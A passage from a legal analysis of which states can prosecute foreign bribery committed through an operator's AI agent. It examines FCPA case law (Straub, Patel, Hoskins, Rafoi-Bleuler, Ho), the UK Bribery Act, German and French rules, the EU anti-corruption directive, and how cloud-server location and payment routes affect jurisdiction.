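The brother's $60,000 and the company's $2 million contract are both benefits, but they affect jurisdiction differently. The brother's money is part of the giving, so the place where he received it can count as a place where the offence occurred. The contract appears in Article 1 only as the payer's aim, and the offence is complete whether or not the company wins it. A state that relied only on the company's profits would therefore be claiming jurisdiction based on effects, which is more controversial than jurisdiction based on territory.

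### Straub and Patel

The United States has the most developed case law on servers, and the outcome depends on who the defendant is. The FCPA divides payers into three groups, which Jenner & Block's *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* sets out.

- Section 78dd-1 covers listed companies, along with their officers, directors, employees and legal agents. They must use the mail or some "means or instrumentality of interstate commerce" to further the bribe.
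- Section 78dd-2 applies the same test to American citizens and residents, and to companies that have their main place of business in the United States or exist under American law.
- Section 78dd-3, which Congress added in 1998, covers everyone else. They must act "while in the territory of the United States", but any act that furthers the bribe will do.

The FCPA defines interstate commerce to include communication between a foreign country and an American state, so a request that AWS forwards from Ireland to Virginia would count. American companies and citizens can also face charges based on nationality alone, without any use of interstate commerce.

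The leading case on servers involved three executives of Magyar Telekom, a Hungarian telephone company whose securities traded in New York. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, accused them of offering up to €10 million to officials in Macedonia, partly to delay a new mobile competitor. The money was to go through a Greek intermediary under sham consulting contracts. Everyone involved in the alleged bribe was in Europe. The American link was a set of emails, with drafts of the secret agreements and contracts attached, that passed through American servers or were stored on them.

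In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Straub* (2013), the executives asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because the SEC had not alleged that they knew where their emails would go. Judge Richard Sullivan refused. He found the statute unclear on whether "corruptly" described the bribe or the use of interstate commerce, so he turned to the legislative history, where bad intent came up only in connection with the bribe. He concluded that the use of interstate commerce was a "jurisdictional element", as it is in mail and wire fraud, and that the SEC did not have to prove the executives knew about it. He also rejected the argument that nobody could have foreseen the route, reasoning that people should expect their messages to leave the country because the internet is so sprawling.

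The ruling drew criticism at the time. Law Journal Newsletters' *Should the United States Be Doing This* (2013) remarked that the court had to tie together several disparate circumstances, and asked whether the FCPA had become a foreign policy tool.

In *Straub*, the server theory survived a motion to dismiss but never supported a final judgment. The only question in 2013 was whether the SEC's allegations would be enough if they were true. According to Sullivan's second ruling, in 2016, the evidence turned out to be five emails. One of the three executives had sent one and received two, and the other two had sent and received none. The SEC argued that the single sent email was enough for all three men. Sullivan did not decide the point, because the SEC had by then found a better link in the reports that Magyar Telekom filed on the SEC's website. Sullivan held that the executives had used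 interstate commerce through those reports because they knew, or at least should have foreseen, that the filings would follow in the ordinary course of business.

*United States v. Patel* had the opposite outcome. Pankesh Patel was a British citizen who ran a British company, so section 78dd-3 applied. He was one of 22 people charged after a sting operation. Rediker (2016) recounts in *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* that FBI agents posed as officials of Gabon and offered a $15 million contract for military equipment in return for a $1.5 million bribe. In Count 3 of the indictment, prosecutors alleged that Patel had sent a purchase agreement by DHL from the United Kingdom to Washington.

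FCPA Professor's *Significant dd-3 Development in Africa Sting Case* (2011) reproduces the argument in court. The prosecutor accepted that Patel had to have done something in the United States, but said that attending one meeting in Washington was enough for the government to charge his later acts abroad as well. Judge Richard Leon asked whether any appeals court had agreed and learned that none had. He suggested that a cautious reading would require each act to take place in the United States and, after a recess, dismissed Count 3. According to Morgan Lewis' *The Gabon Mistrial*, the count failed because the relevant act was posting the package, which Patel did in the United Kingdom.

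Leon gave no written reasons, and an oral ruling by one trial judge does not bind other courts. The count based on the Washington meeting went to the jury, which could not agree, and the Justice Department eventually dropped every remaining charge. But other authority supports his reading. Leibold cites a 1998 congressional report under which the defendant had to be "physically present". In *United States v. Hoskins*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, described section 78dd-3 as reaching foreigners who act "while present in the United States". According to Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit Limits Reach of FCPA to Persons Present in the United States*, the defendant had emailed and called people in America but never left France. The court held that prosecutors could not avoid the limit by charging such a person with conspiracy, unless he was a legal agent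 of an American company.

Prosecutors have often taken a wider view. Rediker describes the cases of Jeffrey Tesler, a British and Israeli citizen, and Ousama Naaman, a Canadian. In both, the government relied on emails that had passed through American servers and on payments through American banks. Tesler went to prison for 21 months and Naaman for 30, but because both had pleaded guilty, no judge had to decide whether the emails were enough to establish jurisdiction. FCPA cases often end without such a ruling. Leibold reports that prosecutors resolved about 77% of FCPA actions between 2004 and 2011 through agreements that deferred or avoided prosecution.

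The case law also varies across the country. The law firm Willkie reports that the Fifth Circuit (2023), the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found the indictment's allegations under section 78dd-3 sufficient against a foreign defendant named Murta. That ruling concerned what an indictment must contain, and it did not hold that using an American server makes a person present in the United States. Bruce and Simeone (2025), in *Anti-Corruption 2025*, still list emails sent through an American server among the links that may bring foreign conduct under American law.

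### The same server under both rulings

Suppose the model in Virginia wrote the email offering the bribe. If the UK company were listed in the United States, *Straub* would help the prosecution a good deal. The request from Ireland to Virginia used interstate commerce, and the director's ignorance of that would be no defence. The request's route was also easier to foresee than an ordinary email's, because someone at the company had chosen the worldwide setting.

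But the company is not listed, so the prosecution has to use section 78dd-3. The director and, in any ordinary sense, the company were in London. Like Patel's package, the request arrived in the United States while the person responsible for it was elsewhere. The few seconds of computing in Virginia would therefore probably fail the test for this company, though they would probably satisfy the test for a listed one.

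A prosecutor could try to distinguish *Patel* on the ground that the package merely arrived in Washington, whereas the model did work in Virginia. The Justice Department has also read section 78dd-3 as covering a foreign company that causes a person acting as its agent to do something in the United States. This reading would cover a company that sent a consultant to Virginia to write the email. But an AI agent is not a person, and although the cloud host is one, it is an independent supplier that the operator does not control. A court would have to extend the statute to software in a criminal case.

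People's movements would change the result much more easily. If the director had approved the second transfer on a laptop in a New York hotel, that approval would be an act in furtherance of the bribe, done in US territory, wherever the servers were.

### The British and German rules

Under section 12(1) of the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a person commits the offence of bribing a foreign official in a part of the United Kingdom if "any act or omission which forms part of the offence" takes place there. England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland count separately, so an order typed in Edinburgh would make the offence a Scottish one. The payer's nationality and residence matter only under a separate rule, for bribes paid wholly abroad.

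Section 12(1) does not specify whether a machine's operation can be an "act". This makes no difference when the director is in London. It would matter if a French company's AI agent ran on servers in London and bribed an official in State P. On a wide reading, the offence would take place partly in England, even though no human had done anything there.

*R v Sheppard and Whittle* (2010), an English case about racist material online, suggests that the courts look first at where the people were. The defendants were in England and their website was on a server in California. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions because a substantial measure of the activity had taken place in England. A foreign server therefore does not defeat English jurisdiction when the people are in England, but the case does not establish that an English server would create jurisdiction over people abroad.

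Civil-law countries often have a written rule on the place of an offence. Under section 9 of the German Criminal Code, an offence takes place wherever the offender acted, and wherever a result that is an element of the offence occurred or was meant to occur. If the official in the test case had read the offer in Berlin, a German court could probably treat the offer's arrival there as such a result.

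A server in Frankfurt would be a weaker basis for German jurisdiction. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that someone who had uploaded swastikas to YouTube from the Czech Republic had acted where they were physically present, even though people in Germany could watch. By that reasoning, the director acted in London. No result of the offence occurred at the server either, because writing an email is not an element of bribery until the email reaches someone.

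### The argument that computing in a state is acting there

No court appears to have decided whether running an AI agent in a state amounts to acting there. The argument that it does can be set out in five premises.

1. An offence takes place partly in a state if an act that forms part of it takes place there.
2. When a person commits a crime with a tool, what the tool does is the person's own act.
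3. An act that a person performs with a tool takes place, at least partly, where the tool operates.
4. An AI agent operates where its model and the software around the model run.
5. Writing the offer, or the command to pay, is part of the bribery.

It follows that an operator whose model writes the offer on an Irish server commits the offence partly in Ireland.

The premise about partial offences comes almost directly from Article 4(1) and section 12(1), and the premise about tools is the ordinary reading of Variant A. The premise about where an AI agent operates depends on the location of its hardware, which can be in more than one country. When AWS forwards a request to Virginia, only the call to the model has to go there. The surrounding software can stay in Ireland, so a model in Virginia may write an email that software in Ireland then sends.

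Most of the dispute would be about whether the act takes place where the tool operates. When someone shoots a person across a border or mails them poison, courts readily accept jurisdiction both where the sender or shooter was and where the harm occurred. A server is in neither place. It is like a telephone exchange, which has never seemed to be a place where callers commit crimes.

The best support comes from cases in which someone commits a crime through an unwitting person. German lawyers generally accept that the offender also commits the crime where that person acts. If the director had sent an unsuspecting assistant to Dublin to write and post the offer, the offence would take place partly in Ireland. The AI agent does the assistant's work, so the comparison is fair. The opposing argument is that the law can attribute a human assistant's conduct to someone else, but a server engages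 in no conduct that could be attributed.

The premise that writing the offer is part of the bribery is stronger for a model, which composes the message, than for a mail server, which only copies it. Its strength also depends on the variant. In Variant A, the director chose the official, the brother and the sum, and the model only put the offer into words, whereas in Variant B all of those choices were made on the server. Ireland's argument that something important happened on the server is therefore strongest in Variant B, where the director's intention is hardest to prove.

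### Objections to counting the server

A person can receive an offer in a place they are in only by accident. An official who opens the offer while changing planes in Paris has received it in France, and a French prosecutor would not have to show that anyone planned it that way. This is a reply to the objection that the software ran in Virginia only because a server was free there, and that the operator wanted a port contract and had no interest in Virginia.

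This reply works better for Ireland than for Virginia. The company chose Ireland as its home region and ran the AI agent there for the whole job, but accepted Virginia only as one of many places a request might go. Similarly, an American court may not hear a civil case against someone whose only contacts with the country are "random", "fortuitous" or "attenuated". Sullivan had to apply that test separately to the Magyar Telekom executives. In 2016 he found it reasonable to try them in New York, relying on the American interest in protecting investors and the integrity of the exchanges. The United States has no comparable interest in an unlisted company whose request was routed to Virginia.

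An operator may also object that it did not know where the computing took place. Under *Straub*, American law does not require knowledge of the route, at least for listed companies. Prosecution is also less unfair than it may seem. The usual worry is that people will break a law they had no reason to think applied to them, but the director was already subject to a British law against the same conduct and could hardly complain of surprise that Irish law forbids it too.

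The processing location can also change by the hour, but the location of a bribe is fixed once it has happened. If a model in Ireland wrote the offer at 10:42, processing a later request in Virginia does not change where that offer was written. The main difficulty is proving which request produced the offer and where AWS processed it. If the logs no longer exist, prosecutors may be unable to show that anything relevant happened in their country.

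The most serious objection is that the argument would give hosting states a claim over almost everything done on their servers. Ireland and Virginia host much of the world's cloud computing, and none of the five premises is specific to bribery. If writing an offer on an Irish server is an act in Ireland, so is writing an insult, a political leaflet or an advertisement. Operators abroad could then break the speech or advertising laws of a country they had never thought about by doing something legal at home.

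Overlapping claims are not a problem in themselves, since Article 4(3) of the Convention provides for them by requiring the Parties involved to consult if one of them asks. A state can also use different rules for different crimes. It could count a server on its territory towards jurisdiction over foreign bribery, which all Parties must punish, and ignore it for offences on which countries disagree. Courts can also require more than a trace of activity in their country. The English "substantial measure" test does this, as does the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Libman v The Queen* (1985), which requires a "real and substantial link" between the offence and Canada.

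A limit of that kind makes the argument much more reasonable. A server would not count if it only stored or forwarded a message, but it might count if the model wrote the offer or the payment command there, particularly if the operator chose the country and ran the AI agent there throughout. The servers should never be the only place that counts, because the operator could then decide which states could prosecute by choosing a cloud region.

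### The result in the four states

The United Kingdom has a good territorial claim. In Variant A the director gave the order in London, and an English court would readily treat the order as an act that forms part of the offence under section 12(1). The same is true in Variant B if the prosecution proves that the director intended a bribe. A court is unlikely to accept a defence that setting a commercial goal was only preparation. The director did nothing further, so that defence would mean that nobody on the paying side committed the offence anywhere.

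Ireland's claim to jurisdiction is arguable. Its Criminal Justice (Corruption Offences) Act 2018 allows Irish courts to try an offence when only some of the acts that make it up took place in Ireland, and Commentary 25 favours a broad reading. The prosecution would argue that the model wrote the offer in Ireland and the software sent it from there. The defence would reply that no person acted in Ireland. An Irish court could reasonably accept either argument. The claim would be much stronger if a person in Ireland was involved, such as an employee in Dublin who watched the AI agent's messages and understood what the payments were for.

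The United States probably has no territorial jurisdiction over the company or the director. Neither falls under section 78dd-1 or 78dd-2, and neither was in US territory, as section 78dd-3 requires. The American developer and an American cloud host fall under section 78dd-2, but a prosecutor would still have to show that they knew about the bribe. The dollar stablecoin could also link the case to the United States.

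State P has a strong claim because its official read the offer there and the bribe concerned a contract for its own port. State P is not a Party to the Convention, so Article 4(1) does not bind it, but UNCAC requires its members to establish jurisdiction over bribery committed in their territory. The UNCAC provision lacks the words "in whole or in part", so State P's criminal code determines whether receipt of the offer is enough when the payer sent it from abroad. If the brother was also in State P when the tokens reached his wallet, the giving was completed there too, and there would be little room to dispute jurisdiction. State P's courts could then try the director, but its police could not arrest the director in London.

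## Jurisdiction through the payer's nationality, seat or business

The United Kingdom's territorial claim rests largely on where the director was, so it would be weaker if the director had given the order from Singapore. Nationality jurisdiction would still cover that case, because it depends on who paid the bribe and not on where they were. A prosecutor can rely on it without knowing whether the model that wrote the offer was in Ireland or Virginia. It is also easier to prove, since a passport or an entry in a companies register establishes the link.

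### What Article 4(2) requires

Under Article 4(2) of the Convention, a Party that can prosecute its nationals for offences they commit abroad must be able to do so for foreign bribery "according to the same principles". A Party without that power need not create it, but Article 4(4) requires every Party to review whether its grounds for jurisdiction are effective and to remedy them if they are not. Article 10(3) also requires each Party to be able either to extradite its nationals for foreign bribery or to prosecute them, so a Party that never extradites its nationals needs some way to try them at home.

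The OECD's Commentary 26 leaves the conditions for nationality jurisdiction to national law. Many countries prosecute a citizen for conduct abroad only if it is also a crime in the country where it happened, a condition known as dual criminality. A court must therefore decide where the conduct happened to know which country's law to check. Commentary 26 treats this condition as met if the act was unlawful where it occurred, even under a different kind of statute. In the test case, the choice of place would probably not matter, because State P has a duty under UNCAC to criminalise the bribery of its own officials and Ireland punishes foreign bribery.

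Some countries apply nationality jurisdiction only to certain types of offence, and Commentary 26 lets them keep their principles for selecting those types. Article 4(2) does not mention non-citizen residents or foreign companies that do business in a country, and national laws differ most on these two groups.

### The British and French rules

Section 12 of the UK's Bribery Act applies the main bribery offences to acts done wholly abroad if the person who did them had a "close connection" with the United Kingdom at the time. The section limits this to British citizens, people with several other forms of British nationality, anyone ordinarily resident in the United Kingdom, companies incorporated there, and Scottish partnerships. It does not require dual criminality.

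Section 7, the failure-to-prevent offence, goes further, covering any company or partnership that carries on a business, or part of one, in the United Kingdom, wherever it was formed. The associated person who pays the bribe needs no close connection to the United Kingdom, and no part of the conduct has to take place there. If a French port operator has a branch in Liverpool, and its German consultant bribes an official in State P to win it a contract, the French company can be tried in England. *Anti-Bribery Conventions and Global Law Enforcement Efforts*, a chapter on the spread of such laws, calls the Act "very expansive". The Ministry of Justice's 2011 guidance is more cautious, advising that a London stock market listing or a British subsidiary does not by itself mean that a foreign company carries on business in the United Kingdom, though the final decision rests with the courts.

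Before the anti-corruption law of December 2016, known as Sapin II, French prosecutors could charge a French citizen with paying a bribe abroad only if the conduct was also a crime in the country where it took place, and only after the victim complained or that country's authorities reported the offence. A government may be reluctant to report bribes taken by its own officials. Sapin II removed both conditions for foreign bribery and extended French law to people who habitually live in France and to anyone who carries on all or part of their economic activity there.

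The French business test applies to the bribery offence itself, whereas the British one applies only to the offence of failing to prevent bribery. If the UK company in the test case had a sales office in Marseille, French prosecutors could try to charge it with paying the bribe, even though the port, the official, the director and the servers were all outside France. The statute does not specify how much activity in France is enough, so a company with a single French customer could argue that it does too little business there to be covered.

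### The EU Anti-Corruption Directive

The member states of the European Union will soon have common minimum rules. The *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on combatting corruption* (2026) covers bribes to officials of countries inside and outside the EU. Unlike the Convention, it does not require that the payer wanted business or some other improper advantage. Ireland is taking part in the directive, but Denmark is not.

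Article 18 requires each member state to have jurisdiction where the offence took place wholly or partly in its territory, or where the offender is one of its nationals. For nationals, a state may not wait for a report or complaint from the country where the bribe happened, which was one of the conditions that France dropped in 2016. The article does not expressly abolish dual criminality. A state may also choose to cover offences abroad in four other situations, if it informs the European Commission:

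- the offender habitually lives in the state;
- the victim is one of its nationals or residents;
- the offence benefits a company established there;
- the offence benefits a company in respect of business done at least partly there.

The test for business is therefore optional, and member states may end up with quite different rules for foreign companies.

Recital 33 of the preamble calls for states to have jurisdiction when someone commits the offence by means of an information system "used on their territory", whether or not the technology is based there. This would help French prosecutors if a director in Paris ran an AI agent on servers in Virginia. It would help Ireland less in the test case, where the servers were in Ireland but the person using them was in London. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create rules, and Article 18 has no matching provision.

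The Directive would not close the gap in Variant C either. Article 13 makes a company liable when poor supervision by a senior person allowed someone under that person's authority to commit the offence, but somebody must still have committed it intentionally.

The Directive took effect on 31 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Stronger EU-wide rules to fight corruption take effect* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith gives 1 June 2028 as the deadline for putting most of it into national law. Until a member state does so, its prosecutors must rely on existing jurisdiction rules.

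### American persons and the people who act for them

In 1998, Congress added a pure nationality rule to the FCPA, which applies even without any use of interstate commerce. An American living in Dubai who told an AI agent on Irish servers to bribe an official in State P would commit the offence even if no email, request or money passed through the United States. The rule does not cover every "domestic concern" (the people and companies subject to section 78dd-2). Foreigners who live in the United States, and foreign companies based or listed there, commit the offence only if they use interstate commerce.

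A foreigner abroad can also come under the FCPA by working for an American or listed company, or by acting on its behalf as a legal agent or shareholder. The Second Circuit said this covers a partnership's "executives, janitors, and travel agents". Employment is usually easy to prove, but legal agency is harder, and two prosecutions have tested its scope.

### Hoskins

Lawrence Hoskins, the defendant who had emailed and called people in America from France, was a British executive of Alstom, a French power and transport group. A British subsidiary employed him and assigned him to a French one. Alstom's American subsidiary, in Connecticut, wanted a $118 million contract to build a power station in Indonesia, and it hired two consultants who bribed Indonesian officials. Prosecutors alleged that Hoskins helped to select the consultants and authorised payments to them, knowing that part of the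 money was for bribes.

The Second Circuit's 2018 ruling against the conspiracy charge departed from the usual rule, under which a getaway driver can be guilty of bank robbery without taking any money from the bank. The court relied on an exception for people whom Congress deliberately left unpunished. The FCPA covers almost every combination of nationality, place and employment, and omits only foreigners who act abroad and not on behalf of an American or listed company. The legislative history showed that Congress had dropped an earlier plan to reach individuals through conspiracy and had instead specified in the statute which individuals it covered, partly out of concern for foreign citizens.

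That ruling would matter if an employee of the American developer had knowingly helped with the bribe in the test case. Prosecutors could charge the employee, but in the Second Circuit they could not use a conspiracy charge to prosecute a British director who had stayed abroad.

The court did let the government try to prove that Hoskins was the American subsidiary's legal agent. In 2019 a jury convicted him on seven FCPA counts and four of money laundering. The trial judge then acquitted him on the FCPA counts, and the Second Circuit upheld the acquittal by two votes to one in August 2022. It applied the common-law definition of agency, which requires that the principal indicate that the agent will act for it, that the agent accept, and that both understand that the principal will control the undertaking.

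The American subsidiary's side gave Hoskins tasks, and he asked for the "all clear" before he offered one consultant better payment terms. This was some evidence of direction, but the majority thought it showed collaboration between parts of a corporate group. Frederic Pierucci, the executive who made the American subsidiary's decisions, had not hired Hoskins, could not dismiss him and had no say in his pay. Hoskins could not sign agreements binding the subsidiary, and there was no sign that it could revoke any authority he had. Covington's *Ex-Alstom Exec's 2nd FCPA Acquittal Limits Agency Theories* (2022) concludes that the decision places a significant burden of proof on American authorities who rely on agency.

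Judge Raymond Lohier dissented. As JD Supra's *Second Circuit Affirms FCPA Acquittal* explains, he thought it was enough that the American subsidiary could end Hoskins's part in the project, and he found that the government had proved this. He also feared that American companies would limit their control over the staff of foreign affiliates to avoid bribery charges. The fear is reasonable, but an American company that directs a bribe through an affiliate is still liable itself. Hoskins's money-laundering convictions and 15-month sentence stood.

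### Rafoi-Bleuler

Prosecutors in Texas alleged that American businesses had bribed officials of Venezuela's state oil company, and that Daisy Rafoi-Bleuler, a Swiss citizen and partner in a wealth-management firm in Switzerland, had set up foreign bank accounts to hide the money. They charged her as a legal agent of domestic concerns, although she was never in the United States during the scheme. Italian police arrested her in April 2019 while she was on holiday at Lake Como. A Milan court approved her extradition, but she went home to Switzerland, and Italy's highest court annulled the order the following year.

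In November 2021 the trial judge in *United States v. Rafoi-Bleuler*, Kenneth Hoyt of the Southern District of Texas, dismissed the charges. He held that the court had no jurisdiction because the indictment did not establish that Rafoi-Bleuler was anyone's agent, and that the word "agent" was unconstitutionally vague as a basis for jurisdiction over a foreigner. Dechert's *Federal Court Rejects DOJ's Novel and Extraterritorial Effort To Extend FCPA Jurisdiction* (2021) presented the ruling as another court decision limiting the FCPA.

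The Fifth Circuit reversed the dismissal 15 months later in *United States v. Rafoi Bleuler* (2023), which also covered Murta, who worked for another Swiss firm. The court explained that whether a statute applies abroad is a question about the merits of the charge and does not affect a court's power to hear the case. The indictment stated that both defendants were agents of a domestic concern, and this was enough to go to trial. The court also held that the term "agent" is not vague. According to Willkie, the court reinstated the money-laundering charges too, since that statute does not require the defendant to have been in the United States.

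The Second Circuit's agency ruling in *Hoskins* concerned what prosecutors must prove at trial, while the Fifth Circuit's ruling in the Texas appeal concerned what they must allege beforehand, so the two do not conflict. A weak agency theory may therefore survive long enough to put pressure on a foreign defendant and still fail before a jury. The Fifth Circuit expressly neither accepted nor rejected the conspiracy theory that failed in *Hoskins*, so that question remained open in that circuit.

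### Whether the operator is the developer's legal agent

The UK company used an American developer's model to write its offer. Using the model did not by itself make the company the developer's legal agent, so it does not bring the company under section 78dd-2 as an agent of a domestic concern. Calling the software an "AI agent" does not change the legal relationship between the two companies.

None of the three elements of agency is present. By selling access to a model, the developer indicated only that the customer could use it for the customer's own purposes. The UK company accepted the terms of service but did not agree to represent anyone. Neither company thought the developer was in charge of the port bid, which the developer probably did not know about.

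The developer's control over its product does not make the UK company its agent, although a prosecutor could argue that the developer has more power than Alstom's American subsidiary had over Hoskins. The developer's training and safeguards shape every message the model writes, and it can close the customer's account. But it cannot decide whether the UK company bids, at what price, or who works on the bid, and if it closed the account, the company could carry on with another model. The UK company also pays the developer, whereas a principal would normally pay its agent, and nothing the company signs in State P binds the developer. On these facts even Lohier's broader view would not help the prosecutor, because the developer never gave the company any authority that could be revoked.

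Section 78dd-2 would not cover the UK company either if the developer were somehow its legal agent. The section covers those who act for American companies, but in that case the American company would be acting for the foreign one. Having an American supplier does not bring a foreign company under the section. The same reasoning applies to an American cloud host and to the issuer of the stablecoin.

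A jury could find that the UK company was the developer's legal agent if the port contract had included licences for the developer's own software and the developer had appointed the company as its sales representative in State P, paid it a commission, approved the terms of each bid and kept the power to end the appointment at any time. The request that AWS forwarded from Ireland to Virginia would then meet the interstate commerce requirement. The source of the model would be irrelevant, because the result would be the same if the company had written every email by hand, as long as some message in furtherance of the bribe crossed the American border.

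### The UK company and its director

The UK company has a close connection with the United Kingdom because it is incorporated there. The director also has one, either as a British citizen or as a foreigner who ordinarily lives in London. British prosecutors therefore have jurisdiction over both in Variant A, wherever the director gave the order and wherever the model ran. The same is true in Variant B if they prove that the director intended a bribe. In Variant C the required intention is missing, so there is still nothing to prosecute, even if the director is British.

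Neither Ireland nor the United States can claim jurisdiction based on nationality on these facts. If the director were also an Irish citizen, Ireland could claim it, as the Directive requires, and would have a much better basis for jurisdiction than the servers. If the director were also an American citizen, the FCPA would apply to the director personally, though still not to the company.

### Changing the operator

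The table assumes Variant A and that every human act occurs outside the United Kingdom and the United States, so only the payer's status can give either country jurisdiction.

| Changed fact | United Kingdom | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Company and director | Nobody |
| Director is foreign and lives abroad | Company, under section 7 | Nobody |
| Operator is a Singapore subsidiary run by foreigners who live abroad | Parent only, and only if its own staff took part or the bribe was meant to win business for it | Nobody |
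| Operator is a Delaware subsidiary run by the same foreigners | Same as for the Singapore subsidiary | Subsidiary, and its director if interstate commerce was used |
| Operator is a group with no legal form | Members who are British or live in the UK, and possibly the group as a partnership | American members, and possibly the group if it is based in the US |

Of these changes, using the Singapore subsidiary comes closest to removing jurisdiction. A subsidiary is a separate company with its own place of incorporation, so it is not British just because its parent is. If it does no business in the United Kingdom, section 7 does not cover it either. The parent is liable under section 7 only if the subsidiary was performing services for it and the person who paid meant to win business, or a business advantage, for the parent. According to Ministry of Justice guidance, an indirect benefit, such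 as a larger dividend, is not enough. A British citizen on the subsidiary's staff who ordered the bribe would still be personally liable.

Congress deliberately left a similar gap in American law. In a report that the Second Circuit quotes, the legislators who settled the final text in 1977 cited the "inherent jurisdictional, enforcement, and diplomatic difficulties" of covering foreign subsidiaries. They relied instead on holding liable the American parent that bribes through a subsidiary and the American citizens who work there. To charge the subsidiary itself as a legal agent, prosecutors would need to prove the kind of control that was missing in *Hoskins*.

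Under section 12, a foreigner who lives in London is in the same position as a British citizen, but one who lives and acts abroad is not covered, even as a director of a British company. The company can still be prosecuted under section 7, which does not require the person who paid to have any link with the United Kingdom, though the company could argue that it had adequate procedures. Section 12 applies according to a person's status at the time of the act, so a director who lived in the United Kingdom at that time is still covered after emigrating.

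Suppose five people meet online and, without forming a company, pool their stablecoins and tell an AI agent to win the port contract for their joint profit. Each of them is a "person" under Article 1, and each has a nationality and a place of residence, so several states could have jurisdiction over different members of the group. This assumes that investigators can identify them.

Whether a state can also prosecute the group depends on how its law defines an organisation. Under English law, people who carry on a business together for profit are partners even if they never sign anything, so section 7 might cover the five if their business was at least partly in the United Kingdom. The FCPA treats unincorporated organisations as domestic concerns on the same conditions as companies. In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* (2023), a civil case about unlawful trading, a federal court in California treated an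 online organisation of token holders as an unincorporated association and entered a default judgment against it. The EU Directive does not require states to hold an organisation liable unless it is a "legal person", meaning an entity with legal personality under national law, so a member state could comply and still be unable to fine the group.

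## Whether the payment route gives a state jurisdiction

On the facts so far, the United States has no good claim against the UK company or its director, but the payment might still connect the case to the country. If the company had sent the $60,000 by bank transfer, the money would probably have passed through New York, and American courts have accepted that as enough for a money-laundering charge. But the AI agent paid in a stablecoin, which can move between wallets without going through an American bank.

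### A dollar transfer through New York

Two banks that hold no accounts with each other need a third bank, called a correspondent bank, to pass a payment between them. For payments in dollars, the correspondent is usually in the United States. Gibson Dunn (2020) gives the example of a French company that pays a Turkish one. If their banks have no direct relationship, the money often goes through one or more American accounts, even though the sale has nothing to do with the United States. Dollars made up about half of all correspondent banking payments at the time.

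The leading case on such payments is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Ho* (2020). Patrick Ho, a Hong Kong citizen, ran a think tank with an American arm and paid bribes in Africa for a Shanghai energy company. In May 2016 he had $500,000 sent from Hong Kong to a Ugandan charity that the country's foreign minister and his wife had chosen. The court broke the transfer into six steps.

1. HSBC in Hong Kong debited the think tank's account.
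2. It asked HSBC's American bank to take $500,000 from the account that HSBC Hong Kong kept in New York.
3. The American bank debited that account.
4. The American bank and Deutsche Bank in New York settled the $500,000 through a payment system.
5. Deutsche Bank credited the New York account of Stanbic Bank, which was the charity's bank.
6. Stanbic credited the charity's account in Uganda.

The $500,000 was therefore briefly a balance in New York. Prosecutors treat this as the American link and have relied on it in FCPA cases. International Trade Compliance Update (2013) describes charges over the Nigerian scheme for which Tesler went to prison. The money went from Amsterdam to accounts in Japan, Monaco and Switzerland. The only American link alleged for the bribery counts was that the payments were in dollars and so went through a correspondent account in New York.

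This argument is sound against a listed company, because a transfer through New York uses interstate commerce. Against an unlisted foreign company, it has the same problem as the argument based on the server in Virginia, because the people who order such a payment are usually abroad when the New York banks make their entries. *Ho* did not settle the point, because the defendant had also met people in New York to further his plans.

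### Money laundering as a second charge

Money laundering usually means hiding or handling the proceeds of another crime, called the predicate offence. Under Article 7 of the Convention, a Party that treats bribery of its own officials as a predicate offence must treat bribery of foreign officials the same way, "without regard to the place where the bribery occurred". If Irish law punishes people who launder bribes paid to Irish officials, it must also punish those who launder a bribe paid in State P, even if no part of the bribery happened in Ireland.

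The laundering itself still needs a link with Ireland, such as a Dublin bank account that receives the money, and there must have been a bribe. The "proceeds" include whatever the payer gains from the bribery, so in the test case investigators could trace both the brother's $60,000 and the company's profits from the port contract.

American law goes further. Section 1956(a)(2)(A) of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to send funds into or out of the United States intending to promote any of a long list of crimes. The money need not come from a crime, so paying a bribe can itself be money laundering. The maximum sentence is 20 years, compared with five for an FCPA bribery count.

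According to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026), the list covers more than 200 American crimes, including FCPA violations, and some foreign crimes, including corruption offences. Prosecutors can therefore charge people whom the FCPA does not cover. In the test case, they could rely on State P's own bribery law and would not have to show that the director was American, worked for an American company or had set foot in the United States. When the predicate is a foreign offence, however, at least part of the transaction must take place in the United States.

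For conduct abroad, section 1956(f) also requires that the transaction, or a series of related transactions, exceed $10,000 and that either the person be a US citizen or the conduct occur partly in the United States. White & Case's *DOJ Global Corruption Efforts Beyond the FCPA* reports that courts generally accept a correspondent bank's part in a transfer as conduct in the United States, even when the sending and receiving banks are both foreign.

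Ho argued that the statute covers money sent "to" or "from" the United States, and that his had only gone "through" it, as a passenger from Boston to Washington goes through New York. The Second Circuit disagreed and upheld his convictions, for which he had been sentenced to three years in prison. It replied that such a passenger could also describe the trip as going from New York to Washington, especially after changing trains in New York. It also relied on the law's purpose, refusing to assume that Congress meant to let criminals use American banks as clearinghouses.

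Freshfields points out that the ruling governs the courts of New York City, where many of these transfers clear. Courts elsewhere may follow it but don't have to, and a case in Miami is testing it. Prosecutors there accuse executives of the voting-technology company Smartmatic of bribing election officials in the Philippines. Three of the counts concern transfers of $500,000 each in August 2016, from Hong Kong through New York to an account in Singapore that allegedly belonged to one of the officials.

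Roger Piñate, a co-founder of the company, raised Ho's argument. The Department of Justice's *Response in Opposition to Motion to Dismiss Counts 4-6* (2025) answered that every court to consider the argument had rejected it. In one of the cases it cites, the judge treated a transfer from Poland to Switzerland as two payments, one into the United States and one out of it. Piñate made the argument again in March 2026, according to MLex's *Smartmatic co-founder moves to dismiss US money laundering charges* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on it yet.

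Smartmatic's UK-based parent company is now also a defendant. The company says the government charged it for political reasons, as the Los Angeles Times' *Smartmatic says Trump's 'campaign of retribution' is driving criminal prosecution* (2026) reports, and a judge has since found some evidence for this. The case could therefore end without a decision on the transfers.

Juries may also be harder to persuade than judges. In 2019 a Brooklyn jury acquitted Jean Boustani, a Lebanese salesman accused over bribes to officials in Mozambique. Prosecutors had relied partly on dollar payments that cleared in New York, but jurors said afterwards that they saw no link to the court's district.

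### A stablecoin transfer from wallet to wallet

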